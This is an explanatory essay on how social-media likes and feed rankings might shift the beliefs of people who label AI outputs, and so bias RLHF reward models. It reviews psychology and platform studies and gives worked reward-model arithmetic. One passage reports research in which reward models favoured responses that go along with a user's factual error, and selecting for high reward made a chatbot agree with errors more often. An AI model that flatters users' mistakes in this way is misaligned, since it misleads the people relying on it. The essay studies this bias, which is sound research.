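# How engagement signals may bias the people who give feedback to AI

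## From likes and feeds to AI training data: the chain to be tested

Companies that build AI chatbots rely on annotators, people they pay or ask to judge AI outputs. Annotators may compare two answers to the same question, write criteria for a good answer, or check scores given by another AI system. Developers use these judgements to train and rank models. Many annotators presumably also use social media, where platforms show likes, shares, views, replies and follower counts, and use them to rank posts in feeds. These counts and rankings are engagement signals. If they change what annotators think, they might also change what AI models learn.

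For that to happen, four things have to be true:

1. Engagement signals change what a person says or sees.
2. This changes what the person believes.
3. The changed belief alters the person's judgements of AI outputs.
4. The altered judgements change a trained model or an evaluation score.

The effect occurs only if every link in the chain holds. Someone who posts opinions they don't believe because followers applaud them may not favour those opinions when labelling AI answers in private. The effect therefore depends largely on internalisation, which means coming to believe an opinion first expressed for approval or another outside reason. People who never post can also be influenced, because a ranked feed determines which opinions they see and how popular those opinions look.

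Researchers have studied these links separately. No study appears to follow the same people from a feed to a trained model; a search of preprints posted since 2025 found none, though it may have missed some. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) come closest to joining two links, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They propose that annotators who work under sustained distress may start to favour emotionally validating answers, and that a model trained on their choices would pick up the preference. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but no direct evidence that it has happened, and the cause they propose is working conditions, not social media. Their algebra is still useful here because it does not depend on why the annotators' preferences changed.

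### Audience capture

Audience capture is the process by which a person's statements, and perhaps beliefs, move towards what their audience rewards. The mathematician Eric Weinstein claims to have coined the term, and the journalist Bari Weiss credited him with it in a May 2018 New York Times essay, which Amor Mundi's *The Intellectual Dark Web* (2018) quotes at length. Weiss was worried about commentators who make their living from their fans' support. Stories about left-wing outrage were popular with those fans, so the commentators had a reason to keep telling them and to say less about the right. Her worry was about their choice of subject, which could change without any change in their opinions.

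The academic work leaves the same gap. *Alex, DO NOT BACKPEDAL ON SANDY HOOK!* (Jurg, Tuters and Picone, 2024) examines about 1.8 million comments from 2017 on the YouTube channel of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. In a television interview that June, Jones partly retreated from the claim that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax. The researchers closely read 1,423 comments that mentioned the shooting and found fans calling Jones a sell-out and demanding that he return to the old story. This is good evidence of pressure from an audience, but it doesn't show that the pressure worked. Jones had moved away from what these fans wanted, at a time of growing legal and financial risk, and the researchers did not measure how many fans objected or whether the objections had any effect.

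More recently, *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026) applies the term "audience capture" to news outlets that adjust their climate coverage to a vocal part of their readership. An outlet can do that without anyone who works there changing their mind. So a finding of audience capture may establish the first link without establishing the second.

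### How judgements become training

Human judgements usually shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences so that it can score any response. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how the chatbot behaved before this training.

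The first stage produces preference data. A typical record holds a prompt, two responses and a mark for the winner. Some interfaces collect more detail. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models, which let annotators show how strongly they preferred one response but did not allow a tie. Lambert says that in practice almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The reasons for a choice are also lost, so an annotator who picks a response because it is accurate leaves the same record as one who picks it because it flatters their politics.

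Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) report in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that most model providers depend heavily on RLHF, but that some also use other techniques and that the process is far from transparent. One alternative, Constitutional AI, replaces much of the human feedback with judgements by an AI model that follows a short list of written principles chosen by people.

### Where people still judge in 2026

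Comparisons between AI answers remain the most direct point of entry for people's opinions. Some come from paid annotators, whose contracts Lambert puts at about $500,000 each, typically. Others come from users, when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side or when they vote between two models on the public site Arena. Ratings from ordinary users can also serve as a training signal. Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes, so opinion there affects an evaluation score without any training. The ranking matters commercially. In 2026, Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million within roughly eight months of the company starting to sell comparison tests to businesses.

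Bias can also enter training through rubrics, which are sets of explicit criteria for judging a response, such as whether a medical answer tells the patient when to seek urgent care. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the spread of rubrics from evaluation into training, where the share of criteria that a response meets can serve as its reward. For one medical benchmark, HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues. Expert rubrics involve fewer judgements than millions of comparisons, but each judgement affects more responses. If a criterion reflects its writer's slant, that slant affects the score of every response the criterion is applied to, and no later annotator can outvote it.

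AI judges now apply many of these rubrics, and people calibrate the judges. In one arrangement that Chen and colleagues describe, a language model drafts a rubric, human experts refine it once, and AI judges then use it at scale. In another, researchers revise a rubric wherever the AI's scores disagree with human scores. Both treat human judgment as the standard, so if that judgment has shifted, calibration will shift the AI judge's scores in the same direction.

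Some tasks leave little room for raters' bias. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and a program passes or fails its tests, so training on these results needs no one's opinion of the answer, though someone still has to decide what the tests should cover. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain that when a reward based on tests or proofs favours bad answers, the checker is faulty, whereas a biased reward learned from comparisons may accurately reflect biased annotators. Rubrics fall in between. They make the standard explicit, but as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, they are still proxies for quality. In that paper's experiments, AI judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while those without one preferred the model from before training.

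Engagement signals therefore have the most room to bias feedback where no checker exists, as with political neutrality, harm, tone, emotional support and advice on contested subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled preference on such questions and form one on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They looked for annotators with highly inconsistent answers in two preference datasets. Removing those annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. People also mean different things by "truthfulness". When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from AI, 49% asked for truthfulness, but some meant sourced claims, others expert opinion and others a willingness to voice unpopular views. These findings show that many of these judgements are unsettled enough that an outside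 influence could change them, though not that social media has influenced anyone.

### What a shared shift does to a reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

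If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. The score difference is the log-odds of a win for A, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally good, but A has a feature, such as a politically loaded phrase, that 30% of annotators have come to favour by 0.5 on the log-odds scale. The other 70% are indifferent to it. The first group prefers A in 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62.2%, of comparisons and the second in 50%, so A wins 0.3 × 62.2% + 0.7 × 50% = 53.7% overall. The reward model is trained only on the pooled labels, so it learns the score difference that yields 53.7%, which is about 0.15. A therefore scores about 0.15 higher than B because of a feature that doesn't improve its quality.

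More data will not shrink the bonus. With 10,000 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is half a percentage point, so 53.7% lies about seven standard errors from 50%. With 40,000, the same 53.7% would lie more than fourteen away. The labels alone also can't reveal the bias, because a slightly better response would earn the same win rate, and only someone who already knows that A and B are equally good could call it a bias. A better clue would be annotator drift, a change over time in how the same people judge equivalent items.

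If the same 30% of annotators shift by the same amount but in random directions, half towards the feature and half away from it, their win rates for A are 62.2% and 37.8%. These average to 50%, so the bonus vanishes. If one response really were better, random shifts would shrink the learned gap slightly, with the score difference falling from 1.39 to 1.36 at a true win rate of 80%. The bonus in the earlier case arose because the annotators shifted in the same direction. A correlated shift here means a change in judgement in the same direction across many annotators, which averaging does not remove.

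This can happen even if the annotators have not influenced one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with their own example, in which a fifth of labels shift by 15 percentage points. The win rate rises to 53% and the bonus is about 0.12, whether or not the annotators are independent. Dependence between annotators makes the shift harder to measure. If they work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, then 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. With the same correction applied to 10,000 comparisons, each by a different person, the 53.7% is only 1.6 standard errors from 50%. An auditor could easily attribute that to chance, but the reward model would still learn the bonus. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so 0.1 is a guess.

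Whether a bonus of 0.15 is harmless depends on how hard developers then train against the reward model. In the idealised version of RLHF that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, the bonus multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives A instead of B by e^(bonus/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first, it chooses A 53.7% of the time when λ is 1, the same as the annotators, and about 81% of the time when λ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this, and the values of λ are illustrative.

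Experimental evidence supports the last step, from bias in the reward to bias in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own, and generated 64 responses that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot generate several responses to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. Generating more responses made the chatbot agree with errors more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. Because the experiment starts from finished reward models, it cannot show where their annotators' preference for agreement came from.

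Whether engagement signals could push annotators in a common direction probably depends on the signal. Likes come mostly from a person's own audience, so annotators with opposed audiences might shift in opposite directions, and in a politically balanced pool these shifts would largely cancel. But pools are often unbalanced. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that developers have often drawn their samples from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. A feed algorithm, by contrast, serves a whole platform. If it gives one kind of content more prominence for everybody, even annotators who share no followers could shift together.

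## Likes on Twitter and whether people come to believe what earns them

The largest test of the chain's first link, from engagement signals to what people say, comes from Twitter (now X). In 2021, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues reported in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* that users who got more likes and shares for morally outraged tweets wrote slightly more of them the next day. The study covered 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about the 2018 hearings to confirm Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The others had tweeted about United Airlines having a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked plane in 2017. This second group was less politically engaged, so the researchers could check whether the result held beyond keen partisans.

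The researchers built a classifier to find the outraged tweets. They counted a tweet as outraged if its writer responded to a perceived moral violation with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. Annotators applied this definition to 26,000 tweets from five controversies, and a neural network trained on their labels matched them 75% of the time. That is too inaccurate to reveal much about any single tweet, but accurate enough to track changes over thousands. Political differences did little to make annotators apply this detailed definition less consistently. Groups of five that mixed liberals and conservatives agreed with one another almost as well as groups of five with the same politics (a reliability of 0.69 against 0.70).

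The main analysis was a time-lagged regression that related the number of outraged tweets a user wrote each day to the likes and shares on their outraged tweets from the day before. It adjusted for how much the person tweeted, their follower count, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. The last adjustment matters because people who get more feedback tend to tweet more of everything. Doubling the feedback on outraged tweets predicted 2–3% more outraged tweets the next day.

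Brady and colleagues argue that an effect this small could still add up over time, or matter for politicians whose feedback can far more than double. But the 2–3% rise would not compound daily, because each further rise would need roughly another doubling of likes. The effect was also smaller for people who had been on the platform longer. The researchers suggest that these users had already made their larger adjustments. If so, a daily estimate from established users understates the total change. This is plausible, but the researchers did not follow new users through their first months on the platform.

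They also tested whether surprising feedback affected later outrage, as theories of reward learning predict. When a day's outraged tweets earned more feedback than the previous week's average, both groups expressed more outrage the next day. When the tweets earned less, only the politically engaged group expressed less outrage. People notice the likes they get more than the likes they don't, so getting more likes may increase outrage more reliably than getting fewer reduces it.

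### Learning from rewards and learning a norm

In reinforcement learning, people post more of what has earned them likes. In norm learning, they copy what others in their network post, which they can do without receiving any likes. To look for norm learning, Brady and colleagues estimated the political leanings of each user's followers and of the accounts the user followed. Users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for how extreme the users were themselves. Their outrage also depended less on likes, perhaps because they had already seen in their feed what the network approved of.

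These patterns could have other causes. For example, outraged people may seek out extreme networks. The researchers therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, each with 120 participants, all liberals because the tweets were left-leaning. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets. In one group, nine of the 12 tweets expressed outrage and showed about ten times as many likes as the other three. In the other group, none expressed outrage. Every participant then chose between an outraged and a neutral tweet to repost, 30 times, and saw after each choice how many likes the chosen tweet had earned.

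In the first experiment, outraged tweets usually earned more likes. In their first choice, before receiving any likes, participants who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while the others favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. As likes came in, both groups chose outrage more often, though the group with the outraged feed changed more slowly. The second experiment rewarded whichever kind of tweet had been normal in the participant's feed, and people learned to choose neutral tweets when those earned the likes. So whether likes encourage outrage depends on what the audience wants.

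The experiments show that likes and norms can change what people post, at least in a laboratory. They cannot show that people changed their minds, because participants were instructed to learn the network's preferences and earned a bonus that depended on likes, so they could do the task perfectly while disagreeing with every tweet.

Norm learning could make annotators' shifts more alike than likes would, because it gives everyone in the same network a reason to move in the same direction.

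### Saying it, feeling it and believing it

Brady and colleagues say all their conclusions are about expressions of outrage, not the emotion itself, which they could not measure. They also suggest that social media may separate the two. Later evidence is mixed. In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, people's reported outrage was 0.19 standard deviations higher when they had been using Twitter. People therefore seem to feel some of the outrage they express, though they may also open Twitter when they are already angry, and a passing mood doesn't show that their opinions have changed.

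A follow-up project by Brady contacted 333 people within 15 minutes of their posting a tweet and asked how outraged they had been. PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023) reports that 650 observers judged the posters to be more outraged than the posters said they were. Observers did not overestimate happiness in the same way. Perhaps the posters wrote more angrily than they felt, or readers saw anger that wasn't there. Either way, someone who learns norms from a feed may learn an exaggerated version of them.

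*Silence and Noise* (2026) reports a survey in which about 29% of respondents said they amplify their true opinions online. On average, respondents also agreed that their public posts differ from their private beliefs and that they feel inclined to conform. But the survey would miss anyone who began by exaggerating and came to believe the exaggeration, because they would no longer notice a difference between their posts and their beliefs.

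Psychologists have long distinguished these cases. In 1961 Herbert Kelman described three ways people take on opinions from others. In compliance, a person says what others want to hear, to gain approval or avoid punishment. In identification, they adopt an opinion as part of a relationship with a person or group they value. In internalisation, they accept it because it fits their own values, and it gradually stops depending on whoever first encouraged it. An observer can't tell the three apart from what people say in public. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing people working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer. Of the many who went along with the group, some later said they had thought their own eyes were at fault, while others said they had feared being judged.

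People who have internalised an opinion should keep expressing it after the audience leaves, while those who were only complying should stop. The best test is therefore to give people approval for an opinion, wait, and ask them again in private.

### Approval from strangers in Leipzig

Sarközi, Jütersonke and colleagues (2022) tested social feedback theory in *The effects of social feedback on private opinions*. The theory holds that approval is rewarding enough to strengthen a person's attachment to an opinion until it becomes their private view, and it predicts that rejection weakens the opinion. The researchers expected one approving comment and one rejecting comment to cancel out.

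Participants in Leipzig first completed an anonymous online survey, where they rated their agreement with the statement "The killing and eating of animals is part of human nature" from 0 to 100. Most then came to a laboratory, where they gave their opinion on the statement again, supposedly to two anonymous group members, and had five minutes to explain it in writing. The group members did not exist, and a computer showed each participant two prewritten comments, chosen at random from ten supportive and ten critical ones. Up to 14 days later, participants answered the online survey again. A control group took only the two surveys. The analysis included 229 people.

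| Feedback in the laboratory | People | Mean agreement before | Mean agreement after | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 57 | 45.8 | 46.1 | +0.3 (−5.8 to 6.4) |
| Two supportive comments | 37 | 49.2 | 46.4 | −2.9 (−12.3 to 6.6) |
| Two critical comments | 54 | 53.9 | 50.3 | −3.6 (−10.2 to 3.0) |
| One of each | 81 | 37.0 | 30.8 | −6.3 (−11.5 to −1.0) |

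Only the group that received mixed comments changed significantly, though the researchers had expected it not to change. At the start, its members also agreed with the statement much less than those who later received two critical comments (37.0 against 53.9), a gap that arose by chance in the random assignment.

In theory, approval should move supporters of a statement up the scale and opponents down, so the averages in the table are not the best test of its effect. Sarközi and colleagues therefore analysed the two camps separately. Among people who received approval, the ratings of those who began at 50 or above fell by about 10 points, and the ratings of those who began below 50 rose by nearly 6. Ratings in the control group changed in much the same way, falling by 7.3 points in the first camp and rising by 7.5 in the second, so approval made no clear difference. Such shifts happen when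 people give a somewhat extreme answer on one occasion and a more typical one on the next.

The paper's abstract is more positive. According to it, social feedback "was found to have longer-term effects on private opinions", and the discussion concludes that feedback has an influence and that its kind matters. Yet the results section reports no statistically significant differences between the groups in these separate analyses. A significant change in one group and an insignificant change in another do not show that the groups differ significantly. From the figures in the table, the mixed group changed by 6.6 points more than the control group, but the 95% interval for that difference (−6.6) runs from about −14.5 to +1.3. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that mixed comments affect private opinions and no real evidence that approval does.

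It doesn't show that approval has no effect, either. Only 37 people received two supportive comments, and the interval for that group is wide enough to include a shift of several points. Two sentences from anonymous strangers are also a poor proxy for years of likes from people whose respect one wants.

The average participant's answer moved by 15 to 18 points out of 100 between the surveys in every group, including the control group. Some of that was probably noise, since it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice. Anyone looking for annotator drift would have to separate it from this kind of fluctuation. The people who received comments had also stated and defended an opinion, which the control group had not. If they did change more than the control group, the cause might have been defending an opinion rather than the comments.

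### Posting about bicycles in Amsterdam

Psychologists call a message's influence on its own sender a self-effect. People may infer what they think from what they see themselves say, or feel committed to a position once they have taken it in public. Winter, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *How social are self-effects?*, tested whether reactions from others strengthen self-effects. In Amsterdam, 161 students read two articles about a proposed ban on bicycle-sharing services, reported their attitudes and then posted their opinions. Some posted in a Facebook group under their own profiles and others in a forum under nicknames. A confederate left a supportive comment, a critical comment or no comment, and on Facebook the supportive comment came with a like. The students reported their attitudes again later in the same session.

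Across all conditions, attitudes moved towards the posted opinion by an average of 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. Feedback had no significant effect in the planned comparison (p = 0.124). The researchers then left out ten students whose attitudes had started at one end of the scale and could not become more extreme. Among the rest, feedback had a significant effect (p = 0.036). Attitudes moved by 0.29 points after a supportive comment, 0.31 after no comment and 0.02 after a critical one, but no two conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

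If this pattern is real, approval added nothing to the effect of posting, while criticism may have prevented that effect. Feedback had no greater effect on Facebook than in the anonymous forum, and approval didn't make students more certain of their opinions. Winter and colleagues note that every student posted something, so the experiment cannot show how much their attitudes would have changed if they hadn't posted. The critical comment also contained a brief argument, which might have persuaded some students directly.

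A more basic limit is that the researchers excluded the few students whose posts contradicted their earlier attitudes. The experiment therefore tested whether sincere opinions get stronger, not whether people come to believe something they first said to win approval.

Winter and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which feedback had stronger effects. In one, people who had described themselves as outgoing or shy in a blog post saw themselves more that way after receiving approval. In another, approval led people to like a photograph they had chosen more than the ones they had rejected. The researchers suggest that approval matters more for self-image and taste than for topical issues, where people have arguments and ideologies to draw on. If so, annotators' judgements of tone and style might be easier to influence than their views on policy, though nobody in these experiments was judging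 AI answers.

### Believing the side one argues for

Better evidence that expression can change belief comes from competitive debating, which doesn't involve likes. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment was random, any average difference in belief between the two sides must have come from it.

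Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. Each statement would help one side if true. One statement for the motion on free movement was about the share of UK citizens who saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without internal border checks. Debaters could win money for accurate answers, which gave them a reason to report what they believed instead of arguing their side. Before they knew their positions, the two sides had given the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers differed by 7 percentage points, with each side giving more credence to the statements that helped it. They also differed by 6 points on how likely the side in favour was to win the parallel debates in other rooms.

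After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap on the facts was still 5 points and had not narrowed by a statistically significant amount. At the two online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, and the effect was still about 80% of its size after the debates. More experienced debaters were about half as biased on factual questions, but just as biased in their confidence that their side was stronger. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The tournament judges predicted the bias and overestimated it for factual beliefs, so knowing about it doesn't seem to prevent it.

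Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the effect to preparation. Debaters collect more arguments for their own side and then fail to account for how one-sided their search was. The same could happen to someone who posts for an audience. If likes lead a user to keep arguing one position, the user will look for arguments that support it and may end up persuaded by them, even if the likes have no direct effect on what the user believes.

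Each step on this route has some support, but from different people in different settings. Brady and colleagues showed that likes can influence what people post, though the effect on the real platform was small. The debating study, which had a stronger design than the experiments in Leipzig and Amsterdam, showed that arguing a position can change private beliefs. Debating is only loosely comparable to posting on Twitter. Reposting an angry tweet takes far less thought than preparing a speech, and people posting to their fans may need few arguments, whereas debaters must win over neutral judges. On the other hand, a social media user may argue the same side for years, while debaters switch sides between rounds.

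The size of the effect also varied widely between motions, and it was only about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. The researchers measured attitudes by donations to charities connected with the motion, and found no clear difference before the debates and a small one afterwards. So even here, people's beliefs about facts changed more clearly than what they chose to support.

### Trading authenticity for popularity

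People may also change what they say to earn likes without changing what they believe. Kanik and Hakobyan (2024) model this in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*. In their model, each person has a fixed opinion and likes other people's posts only when the posts match it. When posting, each person weighs the pleasure of getting likes against the discomfort of saying something they don't believe.

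Suppose that n people among a user's followers share the user's true opinion and m hold another, more popular one. The user posts honestly if

(p + a) × n ≥ (p − d × distance) × m

Here p is the value the user places on a like, a is the extra satisfaction per like when it endorses their own opinion, and d is the satisfaction lost per like for each unit of distance between the post and their true opinion. In one of the paper's illustrations, p is 2 and a, d and the distance are all 1. If 20 followers share the user's opinion, an honest post is worth (2 + 1) × 20 = 60. A post with the popular opinion is worth (2 − 1) × m, where m is the number of followers who hold that opinion, so the user will be honest if m is 50 and dishonest if it is 70. Doubling the distance reduces the value of the dishonest post to zero, and the user will be honest however many followers hold the popular opinion. The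 model therefore predicts that people mostly shade their opinions on matters where they lose little satisfaction by doing so.

In public, this looks much like audience capture with internalisation. When society is already polarised, some people with neutral opinions post partisan ones, and neutral opinions can disappear from the platform. No one's beliefs change, because the model assumes they are fixed. Kanik and Hakobyan do not test this assumption, though they cite studies that found social media often has limited effects on beliefs.

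The debating study is the best evidence against fixed beliefs, because people there reported changed beliefs even when they were paid to be accurate. But the two explanations are compatible. A user might begin by posting strategically and later be persuaded by their own arguments, or might post strategically for years without changing their beliefs. Which of these is more common probably matters most for AI feedback, and the experiments so far cannot settle it.

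### What private judgement filters out

Annotators' followers normally can't see their judgments, so opinions that annotators express only out of compliance should have little effect on their choices, while internalised opinions would still affect them. The effect of identification is harder to predict, since an annotator might judge most answers independently but still side with their group when a prompt concerns a dispute the group cares about.

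Of the actions in Kanik and Hakobyan's model, liking someone else's post is the closest to an annotator's private choice between two answers. Likes in the model reveal what people think, because the person giving them gains no popularity by pretending. On real platforms, visible likes can also carry a reputational risk, and X removed some of it by hiding who had liked a post. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports a survey in which people said they would be more willing to like risky posts in private, but hiding likers' identities did not increase actual engagement with such posts. People's accounts of how differently they behave in private may therefore be unreliable, and developers shouldn't assume that privacy makes annotators independent of their audiences.

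The debating study gives a rough idea of what would be at stake if they were not. A gap of 7 points between two sides that moved equally means each side shifted by about 3.5 points. If every annotator's chance of preferring one kind of answer rose by that much, from 50% to 53.5%, the reward model would learn a bonus of about 0.14 under the Bradley–Terry model, close to the 0.15 in the earlier worked example. This is only an illustration, because a belief about a fact is not a preference between answers, and the tournaments assigned debaters to both sides, so their shifts cancelled out.

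To learn whether people come to believe what earns them likes or only say it, researchers would need to spend weeks varying the likes people receive and then have those people judge AI answers in private. Brady and colleagues warn that secretly manipulating feedback on a real network would raise ethical problems. They suggest recruiting users who agree in advance that researchers may alter the feedback they see.

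## Academics with an audience, and approval supplied by bots

Academics are a good group to study for audience capture. Many have posted under their own names for years, so researchers can compare what the same people said before and after they became popular. Experts' opinions may also influence AI feedback more than most annotators' do, because one expert's rubric can affect the scores of thousands of answers.

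### What academics post about politics

The largest study, Garg and Fetzer's *Political expression of academics on Twitter* (2025), is descriptive. It covers about 138 million tweets posted between 2016 and 2022 by 99,274 academics in 174 countries, all of whom had tweeted in both the first half of 2016 and the second half of 2022. The researchers had GPT-4 list words and phrases linked to seven topics, including climate change, immigration, abortion and taxes, and used the lists to find tweets on those topics, which made up 3.6% of the total. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model, then classed a sample of these tweets as for, against, neutral or unrelated. On tweets that people had already labelled, it scored roughly 84–92 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

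These labels give a stance score between −1 (always against) and 1 (always for). US academics averaged 0.072 on climate action, while a random sample of US Twitter users averaged 0.008. On cultural liberalism, which combines racial equality, abortion rights and immigration, the averages were 0.055 and 0.007. The scores are close to zero partly because about 70% of the labelled tweets took no side. Academics were also more polite. A Google classifier gave their tweets an average 4.9% chance of being toxic, compared with 8.5% for other users.

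The comparison probably exaggerates the political gap, because the US academics in it had all tweeted about a political topic near both the start and the end of the period, whereas the other users only had to have tweeted, on any topic. Garg and Fetzer also warn that academics may express their opinions more without holding more extreme ones.

On climate action, academics with wider reach expressed weaker opinions. Among those with expertise in the subject, academics with low reach averaged 0.158 and those with high reach averaged 0.130. High-reach academics without that expertise averaged only 0.068. We would expect the opposite if large audiences pushed academics towards stronger opinions. The pattern could arise because academics soften their opinions to suit a broad audience, or because moderate academics attract a broad audience in the first place.

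Most of the academics had small audiences, with a median of 533 followers. The top 5% of accounts received 30% of the likes. Likes had almost no correlation with citations (r = −0.02), so academics who post for likes are pursuing something other than scholarly recognition.

Changes over time are a better test for capture, and here they were tiny. Between 2016–2019 and 2020–2022, US academics' average score on climate action fell from 0.077 to 0.067, while their score on economic collectivism (support for redistribution, welfare and higher taxes on the wealthy) rose from 0.017 to 0.020. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, at least in what US academics posted. Individuals could still have moved in opposite directions, each towards their own followers, but Garg and Fetzer did not test whether the likes a person received predicted what they said later. Fetzer writes in a blog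 post about the paper that academics are "tempted by the instant rewards of likes and clicks", but this is his opinion rather than a finding of the study.

The data also come from an earlier version of the platform. In *The Vibes Are Off*, Munger and Bisbee (2025) found that academics became less active on Twitter after Elon Musk took it over in late 2022. Those with verified accounts cut back more on original posts than on replies and retweets.

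### What political posts cost

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) found that taking sides can harm academics, whereas the simplest account of audience capture assumes that it benefits them. They first examined posts by about 98,000 academics on five political issues. Some 44% had taken a side at least once, compared with 7% of other US Twitter users. The researchers then showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of scientists, with political leanings based on real tweets, and asked how credible each scientist was and whether they would read the scientist's opinions.

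| Scientist's political posts | Credibility, compared with a neutral scientist | Willingness to read, compared with a neutral scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 Americans gave the same main results, and a later version of the paper puts the total at 4,000. The researchers also surveyed 135 journalists from several countries, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. They were probably smaller because many of the journalists were liberal.

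These averages come from the whole public, though, and few scientists have followers who resemble it. Democratic respondents found Democratic-leaning scientists about as credible as neutral ones, and Republican respondents generally favoured moderately Republican scientists. In another experiment, people mostly signed up for newsletters from economists who shared their politics. A scientist with like-minded followers could therefore lose credibility with the public but keep getting likes, because the people who are put off may stop reading.

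Even so, this does not show that partisan posts earn rewards. Democratic respondents gave Democratic scientists no clear credibility bonus, and the experiments did not measure likes. The 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected a larger credibility penalty than the experiments found, and many said they hesitated to share political views on social media. An audience may therefore make some experts keep quiet without necessarily changing what they think.

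Streyczek (2026) found that using Twitter increased economists' publications and citations. The study used an instrumental variable, a statistical method for separating the effect of using Twitter from the differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. Using Twitter also encouraged economists to choose research topics of wider interest, but this doesn't show that it changed their opinions.

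### After a first viral tweet

*The Impact of Viral Posts on Visibility and Behavior of Professionals* (Hasan, Cheyre and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study of the same experts before and after a reward. The researchers followed scientists on Twitter from July 2017 to February 2020 and looked for each person's first unusually popular tweet, defined as one with at least 50 retweets and a retweet count more than eight standard deviations above the person's average for the previous ten weeks. They matched 670 scientists who had such a tweet with 670 who never did but had similar followings and posting habits.

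The scientists with a viral tweet posted more than before for up to 30 days, while the others posted less. Those with a viral tweet gained a median of 133 followers over the ten weeks after it, against 34 for the comparison group. Their new tweets also resembled the viral one more than their earlier tweets had, throughout the 75 days that the researchers examined. Tweets from the days just before the viral one showed no such resemblance, so closeness in time alone does not explain it.

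That looks like learning from reward. The scientists' language became slightly more objective and, for about two weeks, more positive, but they did not learn to express outrage. This fits the earlier laboratory finding that people learn whatever their particular audience rewards. According to the paper's abstract, the scientists' tweets also became closer to their professional expertise, but the results section reports no such change.

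Another possible explanation is that a scientist whose tweet about a new paper goes viral has good reason to keep discussing the paper and answering questions about it. The tweets in the analysis appear to include replies, so some of the resemblance may come from scientists continuing the same conversation. News coverage could also have made a tweet popular and given its author more to say. Matching cannot rule this out, because it only makes the two groups similar on the characteristics the researchers used.

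A later experiment avoided this problem by assigning attention at random. In *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a research account on Twitter posted papers by nearly 600 candidates on the academic job market in economics. Senior scholars shared a randomly chosen half with their own followers. According to the University of Michigan's *Can a tweet become a job offer?*, those papers received 400% more views and 290% more likes than the others. The candidates who wrote them also did better on the job market.

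The same design could test whether approval changes experts' opinions if researchers surveyed the candidates privately before and after. It would work best with posts that express an opinion, since liking a paper doesn't necessarily mean endorsing a political view. It would also raise ethical questions. Alvin Roth, one of the researchers on the original study, recalls that its working paper set off a vigorous debate about field experiments in economics.

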